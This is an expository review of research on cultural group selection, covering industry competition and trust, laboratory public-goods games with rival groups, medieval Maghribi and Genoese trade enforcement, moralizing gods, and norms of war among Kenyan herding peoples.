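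The first data set covers 614 American workers interviewed in 2004. Francois and colleagues measured competition by the share of an industry's sales that did not go to its 50 largest firms. This share was 87% for used-car dealers and 1.2% for companies that make chocolate from cocoa beans. For every 10 percentage points of additional competition, the share of workers who trusted others was 1.9 points higher, after allowing for income, education, age and other characteristics. By this estimate, trust would be about 16 points more common among workers at used-car dealers than among chocolate makers. The link was stronger among people who had probably been working longer, but it may still exist because trusting people choose more competitive industries.

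Changes in banking law provide better evidence. From the 1970s onwards, US states let in banks from other states, but in different years. Credit became easier to get, and more firms both opened and closed. Trust hardly changed for the first three years after a state's reform and then began to rise. Francois and colleagues estimated that the reform raised the share of people who trusted others by 1.6 percentage points a year. According to ProSocial World (2021), a state that started at 50% would have reached 62% or more after about a decade. National trends cannot explain this pattern, because the states reformed at different times. But easier credit may also have made people more prosperous, and prosperity might raise trust even without competition between firms.

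The third data set follows individual German workers between 2003 and 2013. Its measure of competition runs from 0, when one firm has the whole market, to nearly 1, when many small firms share it. Among workers who changed industry, an increase of 0.1 in competition was associated with a rise of 4.5 percentage points in the share who trusted others. Workers who moved to less competitive industries became less trusting, and those who stayed in the same industry hardly changed on average. People who had recently become more trusting were not more likely to move to competitive industries, and those who made such moves did not earn more as a result. This makes it less likely that trusting people were choosing competitive industries or that higher pay explains the result.

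Trust is an imperfect measure of prosocial behaviour. Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, had acquaintances play an investment game. Players became more trusting both when they competed with other groups and when they competed with members of their own group, but competition within the group also made them less trustworthy. Employees who compete for promotion within a firm might therefore trust each other but let each other down. Francois and colleagues defend their measure by citing experiments in which people who say they trust others also tend to be more trustworthy.

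Competition may also weaken prosocial norms. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* describes one view in the research on markets that competition strengthens cooperation by making a good reputation valuable, and another that it encourages people to think about gain and crowds out moral concerns. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the rules of the market, so the American and German results may not hold where contracts are hard to enforce.

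### Rival groups in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can vary competition while keeping everything else the same. Francois and colleagues had students in Paris play a contribution game in pairs. Each player received 10 euros. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided them equally between the partners, so a player got back 75 cents for every euro they contributed. Players had a new partner in each of 19 rounds. In the competitive version, a pair received its shared money only if its contributions were at least as large as a rival pair's.

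In the ordinary version, the median contribution began at about 2 euros and fell below 1 euro. In the competitive version, it began below 5 euros, soon rose above 6 and stayed there until the last round. Afterwards, 67% of players in the competitive version said that people can be trusted, compared with 51% in the ordinary version. Players who happened to meet generous partners became more trusting, but so did those who met generous rivals, who lowered their chance of being paid. This seems to be because players learned how cooperative other people were, rather than because they felt grateful for the money.

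But competition also changed which choice paid best. In the ordinary version, a player always loses money by contributing. In the competitive version, contributing is not a sacrifice if everyone else contributes 10 euros, because a player who also contributes 10 receives 15, while a player who contributes 9 keeps 1 euro and receives nothing from the shared pot.

Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, used a weaker incentive. They had 192 Finnish students play in groups of four that changed every round. Each player had 20 units, and the experimenters doubled contributions and divided them equally within the group, so a player lost half of every unit she contributed. In the competitive version, the experimenters paired the groups, gave the group with higher earnings twice the difference between them, and took the same amount from the other group.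 This returned another half unit to the player for each unit she contributed, so she broke even.

Total earnings over ten rounds averaged 333 units with competition and 251 without it, which corresponds to average contributions of about 13 and 5 units out of 20. When contributing costs nothing, a little goodwill towards one's group or a wish to beat the other group is enough to make people contribute. With competition, players also reported more anger at members who contributed less than they did, by 14 points on a scale of 100, even though they could not punish anyone and would not play with the same people again. Competition may therefore strengthen the emotions that support punishment in lasting groups.

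Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, went further and eliminated groups. They had 168 students in Valencia play a similar game in groups of four. In the main version, players knew from the start that the lowest-earning third of groups would have to stop playing after ten rounds. Members of those groups would still receive 50 units a round but could no longer earn more by cooperating. The remaining groups then played ten more rounds with no threat of elimination. In one comparison version, players learned how their group ranked, but no group was eliminated. In another, the experimenters eliminated the lowest-earning individuals and put the remaining players into new groups.

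| Version | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Average contribution, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-earning groups eliminated | 92% | 62% |
| Groups ranked, none eliminated | 42% | 35% |
| Lowest-earning individuals eliminated | 36% | 23% |
| Ordinary game | 35% | 25% |

Neither ranking groups nor eliminating individuals significantly raised contributions compared with the ordinary game, so the threat of elimination had to apply to the group. Under the standard assumption that everyone thinks only of their own earnings and expects others to do the same, contributions should have been zero in every version. But members of surviving groups went on to earn about 310 units more, on average, than they would have if their group had been eliminated. A slightly larger contribution could decide whether a group survived a close race, so even a selfish player might have had reason to contribute.

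### Selection or incentives?

Eckel and colleagues conclude that their result supports the idea that competition between groups helped to produce human cooperation, but they state that they did not examine how selection between groups arises or works. Selection cannot explain their main finding, because contributions were above 80% from the first round, before any group had been eliminated. The players must have been responding to the threat of elimination. Members of surviving groups had contributed only slightly more than members of eliminated groups, and the difference was not statistically significant, so eliminating the weakest groups removed very little free-riding.

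The second half of the experiment also counts against selection. The surviving groups began it by contributing 85% of what they had, but this fell to 28% by the last round, when they no longer differed significantly from groups in the other versions. Only two of the eight surviving groups still contributed more than half. This decline resembles the competition-dependent account, in which cooperation decays when the rivalry ends. But players could not punish each other, and ten rounds may be too few for a norm to form.

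The other two experiments on rivalry do not involve selection between groups either. No groups disappeared, and groups or pairs changed every round, so there were no lasting groups whose norms could spread. Players could learn from each other, but the experiments mainly showed how people behave when their team has to win. Gürerk's experiment comes closer to selection between groups, because the groups had different rules and one grew as the other emptied. But the experimenters designed both sets of rules, so the experiment shows how players choose between institutions, not how institutions arise.

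Past competition between groups may have favoured people, or norms, that make members cooperate when rivals threaten their group, so cooperation in response to rivalry is compatible with selection between groups. But an experiment that shows this response does not establish how it arose, since anyone who expects to benefit from the team's victory has a reason to help.

A better experiment would separately vary whether players know that weak groups will be replaced and whether the experimenters replace the weakest groups or groups chosen at random. New players would first learn from members of a surviving group, so that habits could pass between groups. If selection is at work, contributions should rise over several generations when the weakest groups are replaced, even if players do not know about it, but not when groups are replaced at random. If people are responding to incentives, contributions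 should jump as soon as players learn of the threat. A final stage without any threat would show whether the norm lasts.

The survey data also do not show why trust in a state rises. Uncooperative firms may close or copy cooperative ones, or workers in every firm may cooperate more when business gets harder. The delay of about three years after the banking reforms fits selection better than an immediate response to competition, but competition itself grew gradually after the reforms, which could also explain the delay.

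Selection between firms also requires firms to differ. Suppose a state has 100 firms of equal size, and 60% of workers in half the firms trust others, compared with 40% in the rest. Average trust is then 50%, and FST between firms is 0.04. If 20 of the less trusting firms close and are replaced by firms like the more trusting ones, average trust rises to 54% without any change in the firms that stay open. Replacing all the less trusting firms would raise it only to 60%, still below the 62% that ProSocial World gives for a state a decade after reform. So unless firms differ more than this, workers must also have become more trusting within them. The surveys used by Francois and colleagues record each worker's industry but not the firm, so they can't be used to separate the effect of firms being replaced from that of workers becoming more trusting within firms.

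The German workers who changed industry provide some evidence, because their views changed after they joined new workplaces. They may have picked up norms that earlier competition had selected, or they may have responded to the pressure their new firm was under. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following workers who join firms that survived fierce competition in the past but no longer face it. If newcomers pick up the selected norms, they should still become more trusting at these firms.

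Francois and colleagues argue that free-riders always threaten norms, so cultural group selection requires competition to continue wherever people are prosocial. This is true only if the norms depend on competition to survive, since norms maintained by conformity or punishment can outlast the competition that spread them. A link between present competition and trust is therefore weaker evidence for the conformity and punishment accounts, and finding no link would not refute them.

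### Copying the technology without the norms

A group that imitates a successful neighbour can choose which practices to copy. A village may copy its neighbour's fishing nets but ignore the rule that everyone shares the catch, even if the rule did more than the nets to make the neighbour prosperous.

Norms spread less easily than useful tools, partly because they are harder to see, like the bookkeeping in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*. Their benefits also come later. A better net helps the first person who uses it, whereas a norm may harm its followers until enough others have joined them. In the example of the two towns, the new custom stalled when only 2% of comparisons were with the other town. A useful tool would spread through the old town even then, because everyone who adopted it would do better at once.

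Copying the technology can then make the norm less likely to spread. Suppose traders in the successful town earn an extra unit because they have better ships, so they earn 3 units and traders in the old town earn 1. A trader from the old town who meets one of them would copy the new custom every time. Once the old town has the ships too but keeps its old custom, the gap narrows to 1 unit and the probability that its trader copies the new custom falls to 75%.

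Some technologies work poorly without the institutions behind them, which limits this kind of borrowing. From the 1860s, officials in Qing China bought Western warships and built arsenals while trying to keep the Confucian order intact. Japan copied Western weapons too, but also introduced conscription, new schools and new legal codes, and it defeated China in the war of 1894–95. Governments facing the same rivals can therefore choose to borrow very different things, but China and Japan differed in many other ways, so the war does not prove that Japan won because it copied more.

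Norms sometimes spread along with skills, as the fishermen's cooperative habits do in Boyd and colleagues' lakeside village. This can happen when learners do not know what made someone successful and copy everything they can. More careful learners would copy the profitable skill without the costly habit, so the blind copying that critics find implausible would help norms spread.

Partial copying also has an advantage, because it lets a group combine good norms from different places. One neighbour may have an effective rule against cheating in trade, and another a good way of sharing food after a bad harvest. If one of them conquered the other, the loser's norm might disappear, but a third group can copy both. Boyd and Richerson regarded this recombination as an important feature of their 2002 model. When a group that has borrowed from several neighbours prospers, however, it can be hard to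 tell which of its new norms was responsible. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* recommends first establishing that selection between groups is at work and then examining the separate mechanisms. Examining copying would require records of when each group adopted each norm and technology, and of how well its neighbours were doing at the time.

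## Groups that enforced honesty and fair dealing: medieval traders and moralizing religions

A merchant in eleventh-century Cairo who wanted to sell flax in Sicily could send it to an agent there instead of making the voyage himself. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the merchant had no easy way to find out. Long-distance trade therefore depended on agents' honesty. Medieval merchants left papers that partly show how they enforced it, and historians have used them to study whether tighter enforcement gave a group an advantage.

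### The Maghribi traders' boycott

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from Muslim Sicily, Muslim Spain and North Africa west of Egypt. Historians know them mainly from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded writings. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), the economist Avner Greif argued that they kept their agents honest by forming a coalition whose members employed one another as agents and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. If a cheat later hired agents of his own, they could cheat him without penalty.

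Suppose an agent handles goods worth 30 units a year. He earns 7 units a year for honest service, could earn 4 in other work, and expects to work for ten more years after this one. If he stays honest, he can expect 77 units in all. If he steals this year's goods and no member ever hires him again, he gets 30 now and 40 over the next ten years, or 70, which is less than he would earn by staying honest. But if only his victim refuses to hire him and he finds another merchant at once, he gets 30 now and 70 later, or 100. To keep him honest without a boycott, merchants would have to pay him 30 units a year, the whole value of the goods.

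Greif's model also explains why a merchant would join a boycott over a theft from somebody else. Suppose a merchant hires a known cheat at the usual pay of 7 units a year, and war or bankruptcy is likely to end the job after four more years. When the job ends, an agent with a good name would find another merchant, but the cheat would go back to earning 4. He can expect 59 units from staying honest and 70 from stealing again, so he steals. The merchant would have to pay him more than 9 units a year to keep him honest. Merchants therefore avoid cheats for their own protection, and nobody has to punish a merchant who hires one. This removes the second-order free-rider problem, at least in theory.

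Without the boycott, honesty costs the agent in this example 23 units, the difference between the value of the goods and his pay. With the boycott, honesty leaves him 7 units better off. Greif's coalition thus fits the punishment account, but it is only one of two stable outcomes. In the other, merchants expect each other to ignore thefts from someone else. An agent who has cheated then has as much future work to lose as an honest one, so no merchant gains by asking about an agent's past.

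### Genoa's courts

Greif compared the Maghribis with the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa in a later chapter, *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories*. The two groups traded similar goods in the same areas with similar ships. But the Genoese kept their business secret, and Greif found no sign that they punished agents collectively. He argued that they needed courts instead. During that century they stopped sealing contracts with a handshake, developed an extensive system for registering them, and set up permanent courts.

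The two groups also organised embargoes differently. When the ruler of Sicily mistreated some Maghribi traders around 1050, one of them wrote to Cairo asking their friends not to send "even one dirham" there. The traders sailed to Tunisia instead, and a year later the ruler abolished a tax increase they had complained about. Genoa, by contrast, prosecuted any merchant found in a place under embargo. The Sicilian case is good evidence that the Maghribis could act together, but it is not evidence about their honesty.

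A boycott works less well on outsiders. A Sicilian Muslim agent who robbed a Maghribi merchant might still find work with other Muslims, so a merchant would have to pay such an agent more than a fellow Maghribi to keep him honest. Greif argued that this kept the Maghribis from hiring outsiders even when outsiders knew the local market better. The Genoese did not rely on a boycott, so they had less reason to avoid outsiders. Between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese carried or received at least 18% of the money the Genoese sent abroad through agents.

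The two systems also gave newcomers different opportunities. A Maghribi whose own goods were held by agents was safer to employ, because if he cheated, his agents could cheat him in turn. Maghribis therefore had a reason to hire merchants rather than poor men. In the letters, almost 70% of the traders who appear more than once worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% of Genoese trading families. Genoese agents were usually poorer men, and some rose quickly. Ansaldo Baialardo began working for a noble merchant in 1156, and within two years he had saved more than three times the price of a house by reinvesting his earnings. By the end of the century, hundreds of Genoese were trading in centres abroad where there had previously been a few dozen.

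The Italians eventually drove Muslim traders out of the Mediterranean. The Maghribis had to stop trading for political reasons towards the end of the twelfth century, and they merged with the larger Jewish communities around them. On Greif's account, the Maghribis had tighter internal enforcement than the Italians, so this outcome counts against a simple version of cultural group selection in which the group whose members police each other most closely wins. But Genoa punished fraud too, so the comparison is between two ways of enforcing honesty.

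The case is also a poor test of which system was better. Genoa governed itself, while the Maghribis were a minority under Muslim rulers, so political power could have decided the outcome regardless of how the agents behaved. Greif suspects that the Genoese system was more efficient in the long run, because courts can support trade between strangers, but he states that the historical records do not allow a test. The records also do not show how often agents in either group cheated. Historians infer how honest the agents were from records of how merchants chose them and dealt with disputes.

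Greif (1994), in *Cultural Beliefs and the Organization of Society*, argued that inherited beliefs can prevent a society from adopting a successful neighbour's institutions. This could explain why the Maghribis did not copy Genoa's system, even if it was better. A Maghribi who stopped asking about agents' pasts while the others kept up the boycott would only have exposed himself to theft. The first people to switch would have lost by it, as with the new custom in the example of the two towns.

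### Did the coalition exist?

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected Greif's account. They argued that none of his examples showed that a coalition existed, and that the Maghribis used courts extensively. Traders registered partnerships, had accounts certified and pursued debts in Jewish courts, and sometimes turned to Muslim judges or even the sultan. The historian Moshe Gil, who published 818 Geniza documents, concluded that the traders' business associations were generally based on a deed drawn up by a court. Edwards and Ogilvie also gave examples of partnerships with Muslims, which a closed coalition should have prevented.

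They doubted that news travelled well enough for a boycott to work. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third brother in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders also spread false rumours about each other and did not always act on what they heard. Khallūf ben Mūsā, a trader in Palermo, told his partner Yeshū'ā that he would never have joined him if he had listened to what people said.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts, and that the question was whether courts could stop a distant agent from cheating. He found that all the works Edwards and Ogilvie cited as evidence of such cases referred to only four agency disputes in Jewish courts. An earlier rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, reports that less than 1% of the content of the documents concerns legal activity of any kind, while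 about 15% of the content of the letters concerns other traders' behaviour. Greif also counted the Muslim agents and partners in his critics' examples and found at most ten, among at least 550 associates of Maghribi traders, or less than 2%.

Much of the dispute is about how to read a few letters. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He wrote to a former associate in the west, complaining that the associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote elsewhere that nobody would go into business with him. Edwards and Ogilvie thought the accusation had come before a court of law. Greif answered that the Arabic word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather. He also cited the historian Jessica Goldberg's finding that Abūn cleared his name but still had little success in finding associates. This is strong evidence that a trader with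 a bad reputation could lose business with people he had not harmed, and also evidence that this punishment could fall on someone who had been cleared.

Khallūf once sold Yeshū'ā's pepper cheaply, later sold his own for more, and shared the gain with him, although the law did not require it. The letter is compatible with both Greif's view that Khallūf was protecting his reputation among the other traders and Edwards and Ogilvie's view that he wanted to end an unsatisfactory partnership smoothly.

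Later work has tended to confirm that reputation mattered but has revised the explanation of how it worked. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, held that the business community did use its collective power to enforce good conduct, but in a rather different way than Greif proposed. Her book on the Geniza merchants, Goldberg (2012), describes traders who used both personal gossip and legal mechanisms. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, drew on more than 200 letters to explain how trade could have worked with little or no reliance on courts. In her account, the traders formed clusters of close associates, and some traders had ties to other clusters. In a network like that, a bad reputation could hurt an agent even if news of it never reached every trader, since a merchant only needs to hear about the agents he might hire.

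Greif's critics have not shown that courts were the main reason agents stayed honest, but the evidence for a boycott by the whole group comes from a handful of cases. The traders' letters better fit a looser system, in which many traders avoided people with a bad reputation and courts settled some of the accounts.

### Which groups leave records

Greif says that Edwards and Ogilvie argued in 2008 that the Geniza showed widespread use of courts, but by 2012 argued that it was too biased a sample to show how much courts mattered. The change weakens their original case, but the bias is a real problem. The Geniza holds what members of one congregation threw away, including many letters, whereas much of the evidence from twelfth-century Genoa comes from registers of contracts. Comparing letters with contracts could make the Geniza traders look informal and the Genoese legalistic even if both groups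 behaved alike. Greif does cite a study of thousands of Genoese business letters in which nobody publicised a deal to outsiders, but those letters date from the sixteenth century.

A bigger problem for cultural group selection is that both groups were successful enough to leave many records. If other merchants tried to trade through agents and gave up after a few thefts, they probably left almost no records. To find out whether enforcing honesty helped groups survive, historians would need to know how the failed groups treated cheats.

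### Gods who punish cheats

Belief in a god who sees and punishes wrongdoing could deter people when no merchant or judge is watching. It could also reduce the effort people put into enforcement, since believers expect the god to punish wrongdoers. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan argued in *Big Gods* (2013) that such beliefs helped strangers cooperate, and that they spread because groups that held them grew and outcompeted others.

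A norm enforced by fear of God may remain costly even after all material rewards and punishments are counted. A believer who passes up a safe chance to steal 30 units ends up 30 units poorer than a doubter who takes it. Fear of God makes honesty attractive to the believer, but it does not replace the money. Unless believers also gain something else, such as a reputation for being trustworthy, the belief is as vulnerable to free-riding as faith is in Richerson and Boyd's example of blind copying.

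Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, looked for a link between religion and fairness in 15 populations, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage workers. In one of their three games, a player divided a sum of money with an anonymous member of the same community, who had no say. People offered more where households bought a larger share of their food instead of producing it. Followers of Islam or Christianity also tended to offer more, though not in every game. The researchers estimated that someone who bought all their food and followed one of these religions would give away about 23 percentage points more of the money than someone who bought none and followed neither.

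This study measured fairness between people who live in the same community, not whether fairer communities did better. It also cannot separate the effect of belief in a punishing god from the effects of other features of a world religion, such as regular worship and contact with distant believers. The causation may also run the other way, if traders and missionaries settle where people already treat strangers well.

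Martin Lang and colleagues (2019) looked more directly at beliefs about gods in *Moralizing Gods, Impartiality and Religious Parochialism across 15 Societies*, a study of 2,228 people. In one game, which tested honesty, a player had a pile of coins, two cups and a die with two colours. Before each roll the player silently chose a cup, and the colour that came up determined whether the coin went into that cup or the other one. Nobody else knew which cup the player had chosen, so no one could detect cheating on a single roll. Over many rolls, however, an honest player should put about half the coins in each cup.

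In some rounds one cup belonged to the player or to someone from the same community, and the other to a believer in the same religion who lived far away. People who rated their god as more watchful and more punishing favoured their own community less. They also gave more to distant believers in a second game, where they could divide money however they liked. This supports Norenzayan's argument better than a general link between religion and generosity would, because it concerns belief in punishment and behaviour towards strangers. But it is still a correlation, and people who care about fairness may be more likely to think their god cares about it too.

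Neither study measured how successful groups were. Some evidence on survival comes from Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler's (2003) study of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. It found that religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more costly rituals and sacrifices, but there was no such pattern among secular communes.

### Which came first, the gods or the large societies?

If belief in punishing gods helped societies grow, it should usually appear before a society becomes large. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues tested this with the Seshat databank in *Complex Societies Precede Moralizing Gods throughout World History* (2019). Using records of 414 societies in 30 regions over the past 10,000 years, they concluded that such gods usually appeared after the main rise in social complexity, often once a society reached about a million people. On this view, belief in moralizing gods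 might help hold a large and diverse society together, but it did not help create it.

Bret Beheim and colleagues (2021) then found that the conclusion depended on how the analysis treated missing data. The databank had no information on whether people believed in moralizing gods for 61% of the entries, and the analysis had counted those entries as cases where they did not. These entries made up nearly all of its cases without such gods. When Beheim and colleagues stopped treating missing information as absence, the result reversed. Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper the same year, though they maintained that its main conclusion would survive a better analysis.

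Recording a belief as absent whenever no evidence of it survives is misleading, because complex societies are much more likely to leave written records. Suppose that people in a region begin to fear a punishing god in 1000 BCE, that their state reaches a million people in 500 BCE, and that their first religious texts date from 400 BCE. The analysis will date the belief to 400 BCE, a century after the large state, although it actually began five centuries before. Archaeologists can estimate a city's size from its ruins, but ruins seldom show whether its inhabitants thought that the gods punished lying.

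The Seshat researchers revised their data and published new analyses in 2023. In *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues again found no sign that these beliefs drove the growth of complexity. They concluded that war between societies, supported by richer resources, encouraged both the beliefs and complexity, which would explain why the two tend to occur together. This is compatible with cultural group selection in a broad sense, since it still involves competition between societies, but it doesn't give belief in moralizing gods a special role in making societies large. The new analyses rely less on treating missing data as evidence that the beliefs were absent. They still depend on experts' judgements about what people believed when few or no texts survive, so the question remains open.

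Joseph Watts and colleagues (2015) used a different method to study 96 Austronesian cultures, from Madagascar to the Pacific. They combined descriptions of each culture's traditional religion with a family tree of the cultures' languages to infer the order in which beliefs and political institutions probably appeared. Belief in a supreme god concerned with morality tended to follow political complexity, but a broader belief in supernatural punishment, including by ancestors and local spirits, tended to come before it. The order may therefore depend on what counts as a moralizing god. The method doesn't require ancient texts, but the descriptions mostly date from after contact with Europeans, who may have overlooked or influenced some beliefs.

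Even if we knew whether belief in moralizing gods came before or after large states, we would not know whether competition between groups spread it. The belief might have come first and spread by persuasion without helping states grow, or it might have come later and kept a large state from falling apart.

### Beliefs that serve the people who teach them

Some critics think that moralizing religions could have spread without giving groups an advantage. Nicolas Baumard and colleagues (2015), in *Increased Affluence Explains the Emergence of Ascetic Wisdoms and Moralizing Religions*, found that affluence was a better predictor than political complexity of where these religions emerged in Eurasia during the first millennium BCE. In their view, people who no longer worry about their next meal find teachings about self-discipline and long-term cooperation more appealing. The religions would then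 spread because they suit the lives of individual believers.

Léo Fitouchi and Manvir Singh (2022) emphasised that people can use such beliefs to control others. People who depend on each other's honesty have a reason to tell each other that God punishes thieves, whether or not they believe it themselves. The belief can become common because many people want others to hold it, without any group outcompeting another. The Mentawai of Indonesia, who live in small communities without a central ruler, believe that a water spirit attacks people who fail to share meat. On this account, people who want a share of the meat are the most likely to mention the spirit.

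This account explains why small societies also have spirits that punish selfishness more easily than Norenzayan's argument does. It requires only that people think the belief makes people more honest, whether or not it does. But listeners who know that the speaker has something to gain have reason to doubt him, so the account must also explain why they come to believe him. Fitouchi and Singh suggest that the idea is intuitively plausible because people readily see misfortune as punishment for wrongdoing.

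The two explanations make different predictions. If people use belief in punishing gods to control one another, they should invoke those gods more when they depend on neighbours they do not trust, even where no rival group threatens them. If competition between groups spreads the belief, groups that adopt it should afterwards grow faster, survive longer or attract more converts than similar groups that do not. Lang and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish between the explanations, because a belief that people spread for their own benefit could also make believers fairer to strangers.

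## Whom the winning norms protect: members and outsiders

The boycott that Greif describes punished agents for cheating coalition members but not for cheating outsiders. Selection between groups gives no general reason to expect norms to protect outsiders too. A norm spreads this way if it raises the payoffs of the groups that hold it relative to other groups. Benefits to outsiders don't help it spread, and they hinder it if the outsiders are rivals for the same land.

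Handley and Mathew give an example of two norms about stealing livestock. One group forbids stealing from anyone who shares the norm, while another forbids stealing only from relatives. The group that protects only relatives does worse, so selection between groups favours the broader norm.

A third possible norm forbids stealing from anybody. Suppose each household gains 10 units a year if its own people stop stealing from one another, and a net 3 units from raiding other peoples, after losses of men and animals. For the last column, suppose also that each household loses 5 units because raids provoke revenge attacks and reduce trade.

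| The norm forbids stealing from | Gain if outsiders do nothing | Gain if outsiders retaliate or stop trading |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives only | 3 | −2 |
| Anyone who holds the norm | 13 | 8 |
| Anybody | 10 | 10 |

A rule that protects only fellow members wins when outsiders cannot respond. Restraint toward everyone wins only when outsiders can make raids expensive.

### Four herding peoples in Kenya

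Handley and Mathew looked for this pattern among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture and water in northern Kenya. Selection between groups should be strongest at the scale where groups differ most, so it should favour norms that protect people at that scale. If such selection has shaped the norms of these four peoples, their members should be more willing to help strangers from culturally similar groups than from dissimilar ones.

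The researchers asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 norms, covering cooperation, crime and punishment, raiding, family life and cultural markers. They also gave them 16 vignettes about a character who meets a stranger. In 12 of them the character could help, for example by sharing a well, and in four he could do harm, for example by stealing livestock. For some participants the stranger always came from the character's own clan, for others from another clan of the same people, and for the rest from a neighbouring people. Participants said whether the character had acted rightly or wrongly.

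FST, the share of variation that lies between groups, was at most 0.058 between clans or territorial sections and at least 0.087 between peoples. By the study's estimate, a participant with an 86% chance of approving of cooperation at an FST of 0.05 would have a 45% chance at 0.15. Participants were about as willing to endorse helping a stranger as to endorse not harming one.

Handley and Mathew then calculated FST separately for each type of norm. Only differences in raiding norms and in cultural markers predicted cooperation, and raiding norms had about three times the effect of cultural markers. They think this suggests that selection acts most strongly on norms of war, which help determine who gets cattle and grazing land. They acknowledge that they could not have predicted this result, because they did not know beforehand which norms affect a group's success.

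### What else could explain the pattern

The answers are judgements about imaginary people, and someone who approves of sharing a well might not share his own. This limitation matters less for raiding, since these peoples do raid one another.

Geography is a more serious problem because FST rises so closely with the distance between groups (the correlation of 0.93 mentioned earlier) that a statistical model cannot easily separate their effects. Handley and Mathew included both and found no significant effect of distance. They also point out that differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best, although these differences had a correlation of only 0.63 with distance. In their view, distance makes groups culturally different, and selection then acts on the differences. They also use the distance result against the idea that people help strangers because human psychology evolved among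 familiar neighbours. If familiarity mattered, they argue, distance should have mattered too.

The test is also coarser than the number of participants suggests. Except for the Rendille asked about the Samburu, the researchers gave everyone with a vignette about another people the same FST value, an average over all six pairs of peoples. The rise from 0.05 to 0.15 therefore mostly reflects the difference between one's own people and another. Anything else that changes at that boundary, such as a history of raids, could produce the same result. Hostility might even come first and keep the peoples culturally different by limiting contact. Cultural similarity also doesn't guarantee peace. The Turkana and the neighbouring Toposa have similar cultures, a common origin story and friendships across the border, yet they carry out lethal raids on each other.

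People may also prefer to deal with those who follow the same rules because coordinating with them is easier. Handley and Mathew reply that, in a pure coordination problem, nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates. In their vignettes, the character gives something up by helping or by leaving the livestock alone, so he would need the threat of sanctions to comply. This answers the simplest version of the objection, although Beheim and Bell still describe the stories as coordination vignettes. But shared rules also make sanctions easier to apply. A Turkana thief has age mates who can beat him, whereas there may be no authority that both peoples accept to punish a thief from across the border. Cooperation could therefore stop at the edge of a people because its norms aren't enforced beyond it.

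Handley and Mathew also consider whether people might create such norms for their own benefit, without selection between groups. They think this cannot easily explain why the norms cover the whole ethnic group but not outsiders. In one Turkana area, raids account for half of all deaths among adult men, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Herders would gain from a norm against raiding other peoples, yet the existing norms encourage those raids while protecting nearly a million fellow Turkana.

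This argument is weaker than it looks, because a people that unilaterally stopped raiding might lose cattle to neighbours who continued. Self-interest can therefore explain why raids on other peoples persist, but it less easily explains why a Turkana herder should spare a Turkana stranger whose animals he could take. Handley and Mathew also accept that they cannot tell whether selection acted directly on these norms or, over a much longer period, on the psychology of the people who made them.

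### The Turkana rules of war

Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 recent raids and the norms of war that the Turkana enforce by beating and fining cowards. Those norms also cover whom to raid. Turkana men approved of raiding another people but condemned raiding fellow Turkana from a different territorial section.

A section could gain cattle by raiding the section next to it, so the norm benefits the Turkana as a whole at the expense of the smaller groups within. We would expect selection between peoples to produce such a norm, but not selection between sections, which differ little culturally. However, the evidence comes from one people at one time. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, Mathew recruited the men in a town close to the ethnic border because the risk of raids in the surrounding settlements was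 high. Herders who live far from the border may feel less hostile.

Turkana norms limit how members may punish even cowards. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, asked people to judge hypothetical warriors who had seen a comrade's cowardice. They disapproved of a warrior who did nothing, but disapproved more of one who punished the coward too severely or punished an innocent man. They also thought it wrong for a warrior to punish the coward alone, without first getting the agreement of the coward's other age mates. The norms therefore protect cowards within the group from excessive violence, but do not protect herders across the border who have done nothing wrong.

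The disapproval of warriors who did nothing resembles the moralistic strategy in Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model. But Mathew found no reports of anyone directly punishing a Turkana for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be hard to detect, or that milder consequences may be enough.

### Generosity and hostility in one model

Turkana warriors take risks for their own people and attack others. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, asked whether those two tendencies could have evolved together even if neither could have evolved alone. People in their model can inherit altruism, which leads them to give something up for their group, and parochialism, which makes them hostile to other groups. There are four types, because a person can have both traits, only one of them, or neither.

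| Type | Contributes to the group | Gains from peaceful contact | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes the program step by step. The program starts with 20 groups of 26 tolerant non-altruists, and the other types appear through mutation. In each generation, every group meets another. The probability of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant people in one group multiplied by the share in the other. If the meeting is peaceful, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant person in the other group.

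The probability that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. Suppose parochial altruists make up 50% of one group and 30% of the other, while tolerant people make up 40% and 60%. Meetings between these groups are peaceful 24% of the time and hostile 76%. Hostile meetings lead to war 20% of the time, so about 15% of all meetings end in war.

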